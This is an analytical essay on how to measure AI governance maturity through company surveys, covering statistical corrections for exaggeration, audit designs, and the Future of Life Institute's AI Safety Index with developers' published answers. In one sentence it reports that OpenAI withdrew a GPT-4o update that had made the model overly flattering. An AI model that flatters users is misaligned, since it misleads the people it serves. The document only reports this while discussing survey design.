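King and colleagues tried their method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party, and nothing similar had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a fictional man who could not vote, thought that nobody in government cared about his lack of clean water, and suffered in silence.

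Similar differences in standards could distort Reuel and colleagues' regional ranking of AI maturity, although answers to their organisational questions depend less on personal standards than a bare 1-to-5 rating does.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each informant uses the scale the same way for her own company and the fictional ones. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all informants perceive the same level of maturity in any given fictional company, apart from random error.

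Vignettes correct for differing standards but not for deliberate exaggeration, because the method assumes that an informant rates her own company by the same standard as the fictional firms (response consistency). Suppose she rates the three fictional firms 1, 2 and 3 and thinks her own company deserves a 2. An honest answer puts the company in category 4, but if she claims a 4, the method puts it in category 7 and treats her as a strict rater. Vignettes also fail to correct for self-deception if she judges her own work more kindly than a stranger's. A survey designer should be suspicious of companies in category 7, particularly when the top fictional firm has nearly every control on the list.

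Vignette equivalence can fail too. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on health questions with 52,388 people in ten countries, and on similar questions with 4,528 people in another survey. It found encouraging results for response consistency, but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries and between social and economic groups. In an AI survey, an informant at a large bank might picture "reviews their logs" as automated monitoring with a team on call, while one at a small manufacturer pictures an engineer skimming a file. The method is then least reliable for comparing very different companies, where a correction would be most valuable.

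Concrete descriptions in vignettes reduce the risk of misunderstanding. But a designer who can describe the fictional firms by how many systems they test can also ask informants how many their own company tests, and may not need a rating at all. King and colleagues reply that very concrete questions about a broad concept often give more consistent measurements without capturing the concept any better. Vignettes therefore make most sense for qualities that are hard to count, such as how seriously managers take a safety warning that would delay a launch.

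King and colleagues recommend asking people to rate themselves first and then showing them the vignettes in random order. They usually use five to seven vignettes, which is a lot for a busy executive. With their statistical model, researchers can show the vignettes to a random subset of respondents and use those answers to estimate how different kinds of respondent use the scale. This saves time, but it adjusts for the standards of a group, such as chief executives in one region, rather than those of each individual.

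### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

*score = ln(actual share / predicted share) + prediction score*

In the first part, ln is the natural logarithm, the actual share is the proportion of respondents who gave the same answer as the respondent being scored, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. Suppose 40% of companies admit to releasing an AI system without completing their own safety review, but everyone predicted 25%. Each company that admits it scores ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, and each company that denies it scores ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. The rule therefore rewards answers that are more common than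 people predicted.

The second part rewards accurate predictions. It adds up the following over all possible answers:

*actual share × ln(respondent's predicted share / actual share)*

A perfect prediction scores 0 and any other prediction scores less. Predicting 25% in this example costs about 0.05 points. (Researchers can give this part more or less weight.)

The scoring rewards surprisingly common answers because people's own behaviour is evidence about everyone else's. Suppose that either 60% or 20% of companies skip reviews, and that both are equally likely. An informant whose company skipped one should raise the probability of the 60% case to 75%, so she predicts an average of 50%. An informant whose company skipped none should predict 33%. The first informant therefore expects others to underestimate how common skipping is. If everyone else answers honestly, her expected score on the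 first part of the score is 0.11 for admitting and −0.19 for denying. The second informant also scores higher by telling the truth, with an expected 0.05 for denying and −0.28 for admitting.

Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the other respondents are honest too. The argument also assumes that respondents treat their own company as a guide to others, which a governance lead who knows little about her competitors may not do. The serum rewards sincere answers whether or not they are correct, so an informant who wrongly believes that every system had a review has no reason to change her answer.

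Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the Bayesian truth serum on lists of brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items. This is a useful check of the method because the formula did not use the researchers' knowledge of which claims were false.

### Admissions by psychologists

The closest parallel to a survey about skipped safety reviews is a study of questionable research practices published in 2012. Researchers emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, asking whether they had ever used any of ten practices, ranging from leaving measures out of a paper to falsifying data. They received 2,155 responses.

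Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay respondents according to their scores. Instead, they promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. For one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth-serum score. These respondents did not see the formula but received a link to the article that set it out. The researchers told the other group only that they would make a donation.

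| Practice | Admitted without the serum | Admitted with the serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving some experimental conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Across the nine practices other than falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Only the increases for stopping data collection early and for presenting unexpected findings as predicted were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if the serum made people more willing to admit what they were ashamed of, but this pattern was weaker when falsification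 was excluded.

The study had no outside benchmark, so it could not show whether the extra admissions were accurate. False admissions are a smaller worry here than with a coin toss or a list experiment, because respondents answered a plain question, which is less confusing. But a promise to reward truthfulness may lead some people to think the researchers want confessions.

Lehmann (2024) reviewed the evidence on the truth serum and similar methods and found it limited and generally weak. Most of these methods are too complex to explain easily to respondents, and Lehmann suggests that simpler ones may be easier to test and use. Explaining the incentives can even do harm. *Belief Elicitation* examined a different payment rule, one that experimenters regard as the state of the art, and found that clear information about the incentives led to error rates above 40% and that only 15% of participants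 consistently reported the truth. A survey designer therefore has to either explain a formula that executives may misunderstand or ask them to trust that telling the truth is in their interest.

### Whether a reward can move an executive

A small payment is unlikely to outweigh an executive's reasons for overstating maturity. In the example with 40% admissions, an honest admission earns 0.69 points more than a denial. At $20 a point that is about $14, or three minutes' pay for someone on $250 an hour. A lawsuit over a skipped review could cost the company millions. Even among the small firms surveyed in Uganda, a reward for truthful answers barely changed how many admitted to evading tax.

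A company may forbid its staff to accept larger payments, and such payments give respondents a reason to work out which answer pays best. A donation to charity avoids the first problem and may mean more to a wealthy respondent than the same sum in cash, but it would still be small compared with a legal risk.

Rewards are more likely to work when people overclaim to protect their self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which paying people for accuracy strongly reduced their tendency to forget unflattering information about themselves. A governance lead who has forgotten three unreviewed chatbots might remember them if she were paid for accuracy. However, paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare hers with, and the truth serum is for questions that don't have one.

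Offering a range of answers instead of yes or no is simpler than the truth serum and may increase admissions more. The researchers who surveyed the psychologists also asked 133 people at a conference about 25 questionable practices. Those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. The increase was about 60%, compared with 11% from the truth serum, although the samples and the lists of practices were different. Apparently, people who have done something once often answer "no". A survey could therefore ask how often a company released an AI system without completing its own safety review, with "once or twice" among the answers.

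## Checking answers against evidence and correcting the totals

A better questionnaire can make a company's claim about its AI testing more believable, but only evidence can confirm it. Collecting evidence from every company in a large survey would cost too much. Researchers can instead check a random 100 companies out of 1,000 and use the results to correct the total for all 1,000. However, they learn nothing certain about the 900 companies they didn't check.

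### Four kinds of check

The checks in this table run from the weakest to the strongest, and the cost rises in roughly the same order.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosures | The company has publicly claimed the practice | Practices the company keeps private, and policies that staff ignore | Low, and the company need not cooperate |
| Uploaded documents | A policy, test report or register exists | Documents written for the occasion, and systems they don't cover | A few hours of work for each side |
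| Interviews scored by trained interviewers | The informant can explain the practice and give recent examples | Convincing lies, and whatever the informant doesn't know | About $150 each in a large survey of managers |
| Inspection of systems | The control works on the systems examined | Systems that nobody examined, and failures at other times | Days or weeks of expert work |

Whether documents are stronger evidence than interviews is debatable. A dated test report is harder to invent than an anecdote, but a company can have a full set of documents that its engineers have never opened. The two work best together. For example, a researcher can ask for the latest test report and then ask the person who signed it what happened next.

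### Public disclosures

The Thomson Reuters Foundation built its database of 2,972 companies, the AI Company Data Initiative, mainly from what companies publish. A language model read each company's annual reports, web pages on AI, privacy policies and similar documents, then filled in the foundation's questionnaire for it. The model was instructed to record a practice only where the text stated it explicitly, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample by hand, and the foundation invited companies to correct and add to their entries.

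According to these records, 40% of the companies have a board or committee that oversees AI, 12.4% have a policy that a human must oversee AI systems, and 2.7% have a formal register of their AI models. Much of the difference between these figures may reflect what companies choose to publish rather than another gap between policy and practice. Companies already describe their boards in annual reports, but few outsiders ask about a model register. The 87.6% of companies without a recorded human-oversight policy include both those that say they have none and those that don't mention the subject.

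Company size probably affects disclosure too. Independent AI ethics resources appear in the records of 16.4% of the largest companies and 6% of the smallest. Large companies can afford both more ethics staff and more people to write about them, so the gap may reflect both.

Errors by the language model matter most for rare practices. The model recorded a register for 2.7% of companies, or about 80. If it wrongly recorded one for 1% of the companies without a register, about 29 of those 80 would be mistakes. Checking a random 10% of the sample would cover only about eight of the 80, so analysts would do better to check every company for which the model recorded a rare practice.

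Researchers can check survey answers against the same company's public disclosures. If an informant claims that her company follows a published AI standard but its website doesn't mention one, researchers have a reason to ask her for the certificate. This is safer than treating the disclosure and survey results as lower and upper limits on the truth. Disclosures do tend to miss real practices, and surveys tend to record practices that don't exist, but a published claim can also be false, and the companies in a disclosure database are seldom the ones that answered the survey.

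### Documents from inside a company

A company's unpublished documents can show whether staff apply its policies. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, describe a year-long assessment by researchers at Stanford and staff of LVMH, the luxury-goods group. LVMH had more than 50 business units, each running its own AI development. The researchers asked staff for written answers, followed up in interviews, and compared both with project documents, development workflows and governance materials. The assessment covered nearly the same topics as the Stanford and Accenture survey, which Reuel had also worked on.

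The company had a charter on responsible AI that formally applied to every unit, so an informant at head office could truthfully have reported a company-wide policy. In practice, some units included fairness measures in their model evaluations, while others looked only at performance. Documentation quality also varied widely, and many staff were unsure which measures applied to their systems.

The assessment was weaker than an audit. The researchers had no access to code or system data, so they couldn't confirm that a model treated customers fairly, only that someone had documented a test. LVMH staff chose which systems to assess, giving priority to high-risk or frequently used ones. They left out systems bought from suppliers, which are often the ones a company knows least about. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues don't count how many reported practices the documents contradicted, so their study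 gives no error rate for correcting other surveys.

Staff who thought the researchers were looking for mistakes could become defensive, so the team encouraged cooperation by presenting the project as a learning exercise. Midway through, the team also began collecting written answers before the interviews instead of starting with long conversations. This let more people contribute.

A researcher who asks for documents should specify ones that predate the survey, and should also choose which system's test report to see. A company that tested 12 of its 40 systems can always produce a report if it picks the system, but it will have none to show 70% of the time if the researcher picks at random.

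### Interviews that someone else scores

The World Management Survey has scored management practices at more than 10,000 organisations, including factories, hospitals and schools. Its method is a good model for AI surveys because the person being interviewed never picks a score. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2012), in *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, describe how it works in manufacturing:

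1. An interviewer, usually a business student, telephones a plant manager, who is senior enough to know the whole plant and junior enough to know its daily routine.
2. The interviewer asks open questions about 18 practices, such as "Tell me how you monitor your production process", and asks for examples until the answer is clear.
3. The interviewer scores each practice from 1 to 5 against written descriptions that the manager never sees.
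4. In almost three-quarters of interviews, a second person listens in silently and scores the same answers independently.

The survey is double-blind. The managers don't know that anyone is scoring them, and the interviewers know nothing about the firm's performance beforehand. Each interview took about 45 minutes and cost about $150 at the time, including overheads. About half of the organisations contacted agreed to take part, and their performance did not predict whether they agreed.

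In *New approaches to surveying organizations*, Bloom and Van Reenen explain why they avoid closed questions. Many managers will say "yes" to "Do you actively identify, develop and promote your top performers?" because the question implies that good firms do. A question about how the last round of promotions went has no obvious right answer. They found examples essential on topics where practice often differs from theory. Most organisations have a procedure for dismissing poor performers, for instance, but many can't name a recent case.

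An interviewer could ask about AI testing in the same way, with "How do you decide that an AI system is ready for release?" followed by "What happened with the last one?" The answers might score 1 if the developers decide informally, 3 if a test is compulsory but the team can release the system whatever the result, and 5 if someone outside the team must approve the result and has recently held a system back.

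The scores depend more on the person interviewed than on the scorer. When two people scored the same interview, their scores had a correlation of 0.887. In 222 firms, different interviewers spoke to managers at two plants, and the correlation between the two plants' scores was only 0.51. Part of the variation between plants is real, since two plants in one firm can be run differently. Still, anyone with a limited budget for an AI survey should probably pay for a second informant before a second scorer.

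Smaller biases remain. Bloom and Van Reenen found that scores were higher in the morning, towards the end of the week and when the manager was more senior, and they adjusted for these effects. They also asked interviewers to rate how open and well informed each manager seemed. Scores from better-rated interviews were more closely related to firms' performance.

Bloom and Van Reenen acknowledge that hiding the scoring from respondents is a form of deception. Ethics committees accepted it because the researchers explained it to the managers afterwards and kept the data confidential. An AI survey could avoid most of the problem by telling informants that someone will score the conversation, without showing them the scoring descriptions. That might make some informants more guarded, but they still wouldn't know which answer earns a 5.

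### When managers rate their own firms

The World Management Survey also asked managers for the kind of rating that many AI surveys rely on. At the end of calls to more than 4,000 firms, interviewers asked the manager to rate the firm's overall management from 1 to 5 (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007, *Management Practice & Productivity*). They told managers to exclude their own performance, to avoid false modesty.

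These ratings had little relation to the interview scores or to the firm's business results in every region, and in both well-managed and badly managed firms. Van Reenen later told McKinsey about a version with a 10-point scale. He said the vast majority of managers thought their firm was really well managed, and their ratings were unrelated to any measure of performance or productivity.

The interview scores, by contrast, were related to productivity, profitability and growth. Both measures came from the same manager in the same telephone call, so the difference must come from asking about specific practices and having someone else judge the answers, not from the choice of informant.

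Random error in the interview scores can't explain the weak relationship either. If the scores have a reliability of 0.51 (the correlation between two plants in one firm), a perfectly accurate self-rating would correlate with them at about √0.51, or 0.71, which is far higher than the correlation for the actual self-ratings.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that most firms never compare their management with accepted good practice or with other firms in their sector. If so, many managers' self-ratings were honest mistakes. AI governance leads may be in a worse position, because they have less accepted good practice to compare themselves with. The finding doesn't show how many points to subtract from a self-rating, because managers and interviewers mean different things by a 4.

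### Inspecting systems

To confirm that a company tests its AI systems, an inspector can choose some at random from a full list. For each one, she can find the test report, check that the company tested the version now in use, and repeat part of the test to see whether she gets the same result. This catches problems that an interview would miss, such as a test of a model that the supplier has since replaced.

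Even an inspection can overstate maturity if it covers too few systems. Suppose a company has tested 32 of its 40 systems. An inspector who examines three at random has a 50% chance of finding that all three had been tested, and might conclude that the company tests everything. If the inspector examines ten, the chance that all of them had been tested falls to 8%.

Cost limits how much an inspector can examine, and it was a main objection to the Pentagon's cybersecurity assessments, which cover 110 requirements. An AI survey can keep costs down by checking only two or three controls that matter for safety and that companies have reason to exaggerate.

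### Correcting a total with 100 audits

Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 companies claim to test every AI system before release. Auditors visit a random 60 of the companies that claim this control and confirm it at 36. They also visit a random 40 of the companies that don't claim it and find it at two. The control is therefore present at about 60% of claimers and 5% of non-claimers:

*true prevalence = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 38%*

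The survey's figure of 60% was 22 points too high. Its standard error depends on how many companies in each group the auditors visited:

*standard error = √(0.6² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 60 + 0.4² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 40) = 4.0 points*

The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 46%. That is wide, but it excludes 60% comfortably.

The survey answers are still useful, even though 40% of the claims were false. If the auditors had ignored the answers and visited companies at random, they would have needed about 145 visits, 45 more than they made, to get the same precision.

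Auditing only the companies that claim a control misses those that have it without saying so. In this example, that would give an estimate of 36%, which is slightly too low. The error could be larger, though, because the rate among non-claimers is based on only two companies out of 40. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%, and at 17% the overall prevalence would be 43%.

The calculation also assumes the auditors are always right. If they overlook one in ten real controls but never report one that isn't there, the true prevalence is 38% / 0.9, or about 42%. Having two auditors assess some companies independently, as the World Management Survey does with its interviews, would show how often they disagree.

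All of this requires knowing which company gave which answer, so it is impossible in a fully anonymous survey.

### When companies refuse an audit

Some companies will refuse an audit, and those with something to hide are probably more likely to refuse. Suppose 15 of the 60 companies that claimed the control refuse, and auditors confirm it at 27 of the other 45. That is 60% again, so leaving out the refusals gives the same 38% as before, but this assumes that the companies that refused are as likely to have the control as those that agreed.

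Without that assumption, researchers can calculate the most extreme possibilities:

- If none of the 15 has the control, 27 of the 60 claimers do, and the prevalence is 0.6 × 27/60 + 0.02, or 29%.
- If all 15 have it, 42 of the 60 do, and the prevalence is 0.6 × 42/60 + 0.02, or 44%.

So 15 refusals create a range of 15 percentage points. These bounds ignore chance in which companies the auditors picked. Allowing for it widens the range to about 21% to 51%. The true prevalence is probably in the lower part. For example, if the companies that refused are half as likely to have the control as those that agreed, the prevalence is about 34%.

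Replacing a company that refuses with a more willing one only hides the refusal. It is better to get consent to the audit before the questionnaire. Informants who know an auditor may visit will probably answer more carefully, which improves accuracy but means their error rates won't apply to a survey without audits. To measure this effect, a designer can tell a random half of the sample about the audits in advance and ask the other half for permission afterwards.

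### Using the correction in a later survey

Audits are expensive, so a survey team may want to reuse last year's results. The usual method is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which two researchers published in 1978 for correcting the results of medical screening tests. It needs two error rates, and the audit provides both. Applying the audit's results to all 1,000 companies gives this table:

| | Have the control | Lack the control | Total |
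|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Don't claim it | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of companies with the control that claim it, which is 360/380, or 0.947. Specificity is the share of companies without it that don't claim it, which is 380/620, or 0.613. Claims come from both groups, so:

*share claiming = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)*

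Solving for prevalence gives the formula:

*prevalence = (share claiming + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

With 60% claiming the control, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.613 − 1) / 0.560, or 38%, as it should. If 70% claim it in the next survey, the formula gives 0.313 / 0.560, or 56%. A 10-point rise in claims therefore corresponds to an 18-point rise in actual practice, because many companies without the control were already claiming it, and their adopting it doesn't add to the number of claims.

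The 56% is correct only if companies with and without the control answer as truthfully as they did last year. A new law or a demand from investors may make companies less willing to admit they lack the control. A different person may answer for a company, or the survey may attract smaller companies with vaguer ideas about testing. Rewording the question also changes the error rates, even if the new wording is better.

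The same 70% is compatible with much less progress:

| What stayed the same since last year | True prevalence now | Controls confirmed in a new audit of 60 claimers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 56% | 45 |
| The share of claims that are true | 44% | 36 |
| Prevalence and sensitivity | 38% | 31 |

In the bottom row, no company has improved, and the whole rise comes from companies without the control, 55% of which now claim to have it, up from 39%. A new audit of 60 companies that claim the control would usually distinguish the top row from the bottom one, but might not distinguish the lower two. It is therefore better to repeat a small audit in every survey than to do one large audit and rely on it for years.

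Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result because the error rates have changed. If only 35% of companies in another industry claim the control, it gives a prevalence of −7%. Unless that negative figure is due to chance, companies in that industry must be making fewer false claims. A positive estimate could be just as wrong, but the error would be harder to notice.

### A rise from 2.0 to 2.3

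The same uncertainty affects year-to-year rises in maturity scores. McKinsey reports that average responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 in its 2025 survey to 2.3 in its 2026 survey, on a scale up to 4. Stanford HAI, which worked on the survey with McKinsey, gives the same averages but labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025.

The survey changed between rounds. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier round, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and scored four dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, and operating model. The later round covered about 500 organisations and scored five, replacing "operating model" with "governance" and adding controls for agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own).

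McKinsey does not say whether the 2.3 average includes the new dimension, agentic controls. If it does, with all five dimensions weighted equally, and companies averaged 2.0 on agentic controls, then they averaged about 2.4 on the other four. The rise on comparable questions would then be larger than McKinsey reported. A below-average score on agentic controls is plausible because they were among the weakest areas.

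The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of one level, the difference between samples of 750 and 500 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of 0.3 is about five times the standard error. A change in the regional mix can't explain all of it either, since the average rose in every region that Stanford HAI reports, by amounts ranging from 0.1 in North America to 0.4 in Latin America.

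A small change in how people answer could explain the rise. With no change in practice, the average would rise this much if 30% of respondents (150 of 500) placed their organisation one level too high by last year's standard, or if every respondent answered one level higher on about six of the 21 topics that made up the score in the earlier survey. Because McKinsey rounds its averages, the true rise could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, which would take between 100 and 200 respondents answering one level too high.

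The definitions of the levels leave room for such a shift. Stanford HAI describes level 2 as integrating basic practices and level 3 as having all necessary practices in place. A respondent who has spent another year on the same half-finished project may well feel that the project has moved up a level. People who took the survey the year before might also have learned which answers describe a mature company.

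Some other answers suggest that respondents did not simply become more generous. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share that rated their response good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%, whereas a general drift towards flattering answers would have raised it. Only 8% of organisations reported incidents, so this compares roughly 60 respondents with 40, but a fall of that size is still unlikely to be chance. Incidents may have become harder to handle, or respondents may have become more critical of themselves.

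The answers about specific risks are mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations actively mitigating inaccurate output rose from 55% to 71%, and cybersecurity risks from 53% to 61%. But the share working on fairness fell from 29% to 22%, and on privacy from 46% to 44%. The share with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. These answers fit real progress on policies and a few prominent risks better than an improvement in everything. They are also self-reported, so they can't show how much of the 0.3 is real.

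McKinsey could give a random half of the next sample the old questionnaire, which would show how much the new questions affect the results. Surveying the same organisations again would remove the effect of changes in who takes part. To detect a general change in how candidly organisations answer, McKinsey would still need to check some answers against evidence each year.

### Why rankings suffer more than totals

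Correcting a national total is easier than correcting a ranking, because a ranking depends on how much each company overstates. Suppose company A has a true score of 60 and company B a true score of 50. If companies overstate by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, B will rank above A 32% of the time.

Companies at the top of a ranking are also likely to have overstated more than average, since overstating is one way to get there. If half of the variation in reported scores reflects real differences, which is about what the World Management Survey's repeat interviews imply, then a company's expected true score is:

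*expected true score = true average + 0.5 × (reported score − reported average)*

Suppose the reported average is 60, the true average is 50, and each extra reported point predicts half a point of true score. A company that reports 90 then has an expected true score of 50 + 0.5 × 30, or 65. It has probably overstated its score by 25 points, compared with 10 for the average company. An investor who picks the top ten companies in the ranking will therefore be more disappointed than one who picks ten at random, though the top ten are probably still better than average.

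Regional rankings have a similar problem. Stanford HAI's latest figures put Asia-Pacific at 2.5 and North America at 2.2. If 30% of respondents in Asia-Pacific used the scale one level more generously than those in North America, that would explain the whole gap. The figures for the earlier survey are also hard to reconcile, because McKinsey's page gives the United States an average of 2.4 while Stanford HAI gives North America 2.1. If American companies made up 80% of the North American sample, the rest would have to average only 0.9. Different weights or a later revision of the scores seem more likely to explain the difference.

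Audits can correct a comparison between regions only if each region has enough of them. With 100 audits per region and a standard error of 4 points for each region's prevalence, the difference between two regions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. Halving that standard error would take 400 audits in each region. Most survey budgets will therefore cover a reliable total long before they cover a reliable ranking of regions.

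## Surveying a few named AI developers

About ten companies build the most capable AI models, and readers of a survey of these companies want to know about each one, not the average. Anonymity is hardly possible in such a small group. Even if the survey left out names, many readers would recognise OpenAI from a description of a developer controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

Indirect questions have almost no statistical power with so few respondents. Suppose five developers answer a randomised response question about skipped safety reviews, each with a 70% chance of getting the sensitive statement. Depending on how many say "yes", Warner's formula gives an estimated prevalence of −75%, −25%, 25%, 75%, 125% or 175%. Four of these six estimates are impossible. Even with nine developers, the standard error is about 42 percentage points.

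When a survey covers only a few developers, researchers have time to examine each answer by hand, and there is no sampling error if every developer answers. But each answer is a public statement by a named company. Investors, competitors and regulators will read it, so the company's lawyers will probably review it before publication.

### The AI Safety Index

The main example is the company survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The summer 2026 edition grades nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

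In April 2026 the institute sent them a survey on whistleblowing policies, outside testing, internal use of new models, and safety practices and teams. Its methodology gives the number of questions as 35, but the questionnaire's instructions give it as 34. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The institute had told the companies it would publish their answers in full, and it did.

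Seven experts received the answers along with public evidence, such as companies' safety reports and policies, and news coverage. Each expert graded the companies in up to six areas and chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the grades, and Anthropic came first with a C+. Companies gain less from flattering survey answers under this procedure because the experts can compare them with the public record. However, readers can't tell how much any grade depended on the survey.

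The institute says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and must assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation, given what is at stake. The grades are therefore expert judgements of mostly unverified evidence.

### Checkable answers and general assurances

Publication lets outsiders examine the answers, but some questions give them much more to check than others.

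| Question | Published answer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model before release? | Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | The testers can confirm or deny it |
| Did outside tests finish before broad internal use? | OpenAI said they finished afterwards | Testers and staff know the dates |
| How soon does a whistleblower get a reply? | OpenAI said within 7 days, with updates within 30 | Its published policy |
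| Can the whistleblowing function investigate senior managers without approval? | All three companies that answered chose the strongest option | Very little without inside access |
| How much of the safety framework is in place? | Google DeepMind said all of it, Anthropic and Meta said most, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress | Very little unless the company says what is missing |
| Is there a plan to keep artificial general intelligence safe and controllable? | Four companies said yes | The quality of a published plan, but not whether staff follow it |

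The last question shows that a "yes" can mean little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all said they had a plan, but the experts gave OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ and the other two an F for their preparedness for extreme risks.

The survey asked companies that had implemented most of their safety framework to name the missing parts and give a timeline. Anthropic and Meta left this blank. The survey also asked how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Asking for specifics doesn't help much if companies can skip them without losing credit for the general claim.

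Follow-up questions can make a general answer more useful. OpenAI said it had commissioned independent testing and named several organisations. When asked about its ties to these testers, it listed only three as having no financial ties to it: the American and British governments' AI testing institutes and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had also said that METR had not directly evaluated its latest model, GPT-5.5, so only the two government institutes had tested that model without having financial ties to the company.

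Companies' notes sometimes undercut the option they ticked. One question asked whether employees are protected if they go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or campaign groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", but its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws. Google DeepMind said that it had modified its model after the final safety tests and had described all the changes in the model's documentation. Its note adds that the summary for that model did not mention them, and that the changes were very minor. (The published table gives the same note about Google's model under OpenAI's name too, apparently by mistake.)

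Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures on a list, including a full rollback test and a live drill within the past 12 months, but gave no dates or documents. OpenAI ticked none of the five but described withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering, an event that outsiders could observe. A better survey question would be when the last drill took place, which model it involved and how long the rollback took.

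### When a developer does not answer

All five companies that answered the survey received higher overall scores than the four that did not. On a scale up to 4.3, the respondents averaged 1.83 and the others 0.58. The average for all nine was 1.27, so an index covering only respondents would have made the industry look considerably safer.

Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's score by giving the experts more to give credit for. Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, finished only 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so a small amount of credit for its answers could explain why Z.ai ranked higher.

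The previous edition, published in December 2025, also had five respondents, but not the same five. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI as a respondent to that edition and Meta as a non-respondent. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, named Meta as the only American holdout. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not. A stable response rate can therefore hide a change in who responds.

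A company may decline to answer a survey because it has something to hide, lacks time, fears legal trouble or objects to the organisation asking. The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. In October 2025 it issued a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and its index records which companies have endorsed that statement. A company that opposes the ban might refuse the survey for that reason. Researchers should report a refusal as missing information and look for other evidence.

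### Credit for taking part

The index counts answering the survey as one of ten indicators of how openly a company shares information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, calls participation "a win for transparency". If every indicator had equal weight, full marks for taking part would directly add only about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, but that is seven times the gap between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores.

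Indirect credit can be larger. The institute scores 29 features of whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 and gives 0 where it finds no information. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 when the company began answering the survey. Its score for protections specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8, although Meta said it was still developing its procedure for reporting AI risks. Better disclosure probably explains some of the increase, though better policies may also have contributed.

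The scores also depend on how the institute interprets the evidence. Google DeepMind reported no changes to its whistleblowing policy, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6, a bigger difference than the 0.3 points separating the top three companies in 2026. Anthropic's score for protecting disclosures to the media fell from 10 to 0 after it published a policy that the institute had previously known mainly from survey answers. The published policy may offer less protection than those answers suggested, or the answers may have described Anthropic's broader internal policy.

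Giving 0 for missing information encourages companies to disclose more, but it doesn't encourage them to admit failings. A company that lacks a practice scores 0 whether it says so or stays silent, and may score up to 10 if it falsely claims the practice. A different rule could reward candour:

| Answer | Index's rule | Rule that rewards candour |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Admits that it lacks the practice | 0 | 2 |
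| Claims the practice without evidence | Up to 10 | 2 |
| Claims the practice with evidence | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |

The second rule gives a company no reason to prefer an unsupported claim to an honest admission. A company with a real but secret practice would score only 2, though. Some security measures have to stay secret, so the company could show evidence of those to an independent assessor instead.

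OpenAI's case suggests that a developer can admit weaknesses and still score well. It said that outside testing finished after broad internal use, and that it had no written policy requiring it to notify authorities when a model exceeds its own limit for acceptable risk. The institute recommended changes on both points, but OpenAI still came second overall and first in risk assessment, though it might have scored higher if it had left those questions blank.

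### The G7 reporting framework

Developers also describe their safety practices through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Its reporting framework, launched in February 2025, is a voluntary questionnaire covering seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes every submission in full on its website.

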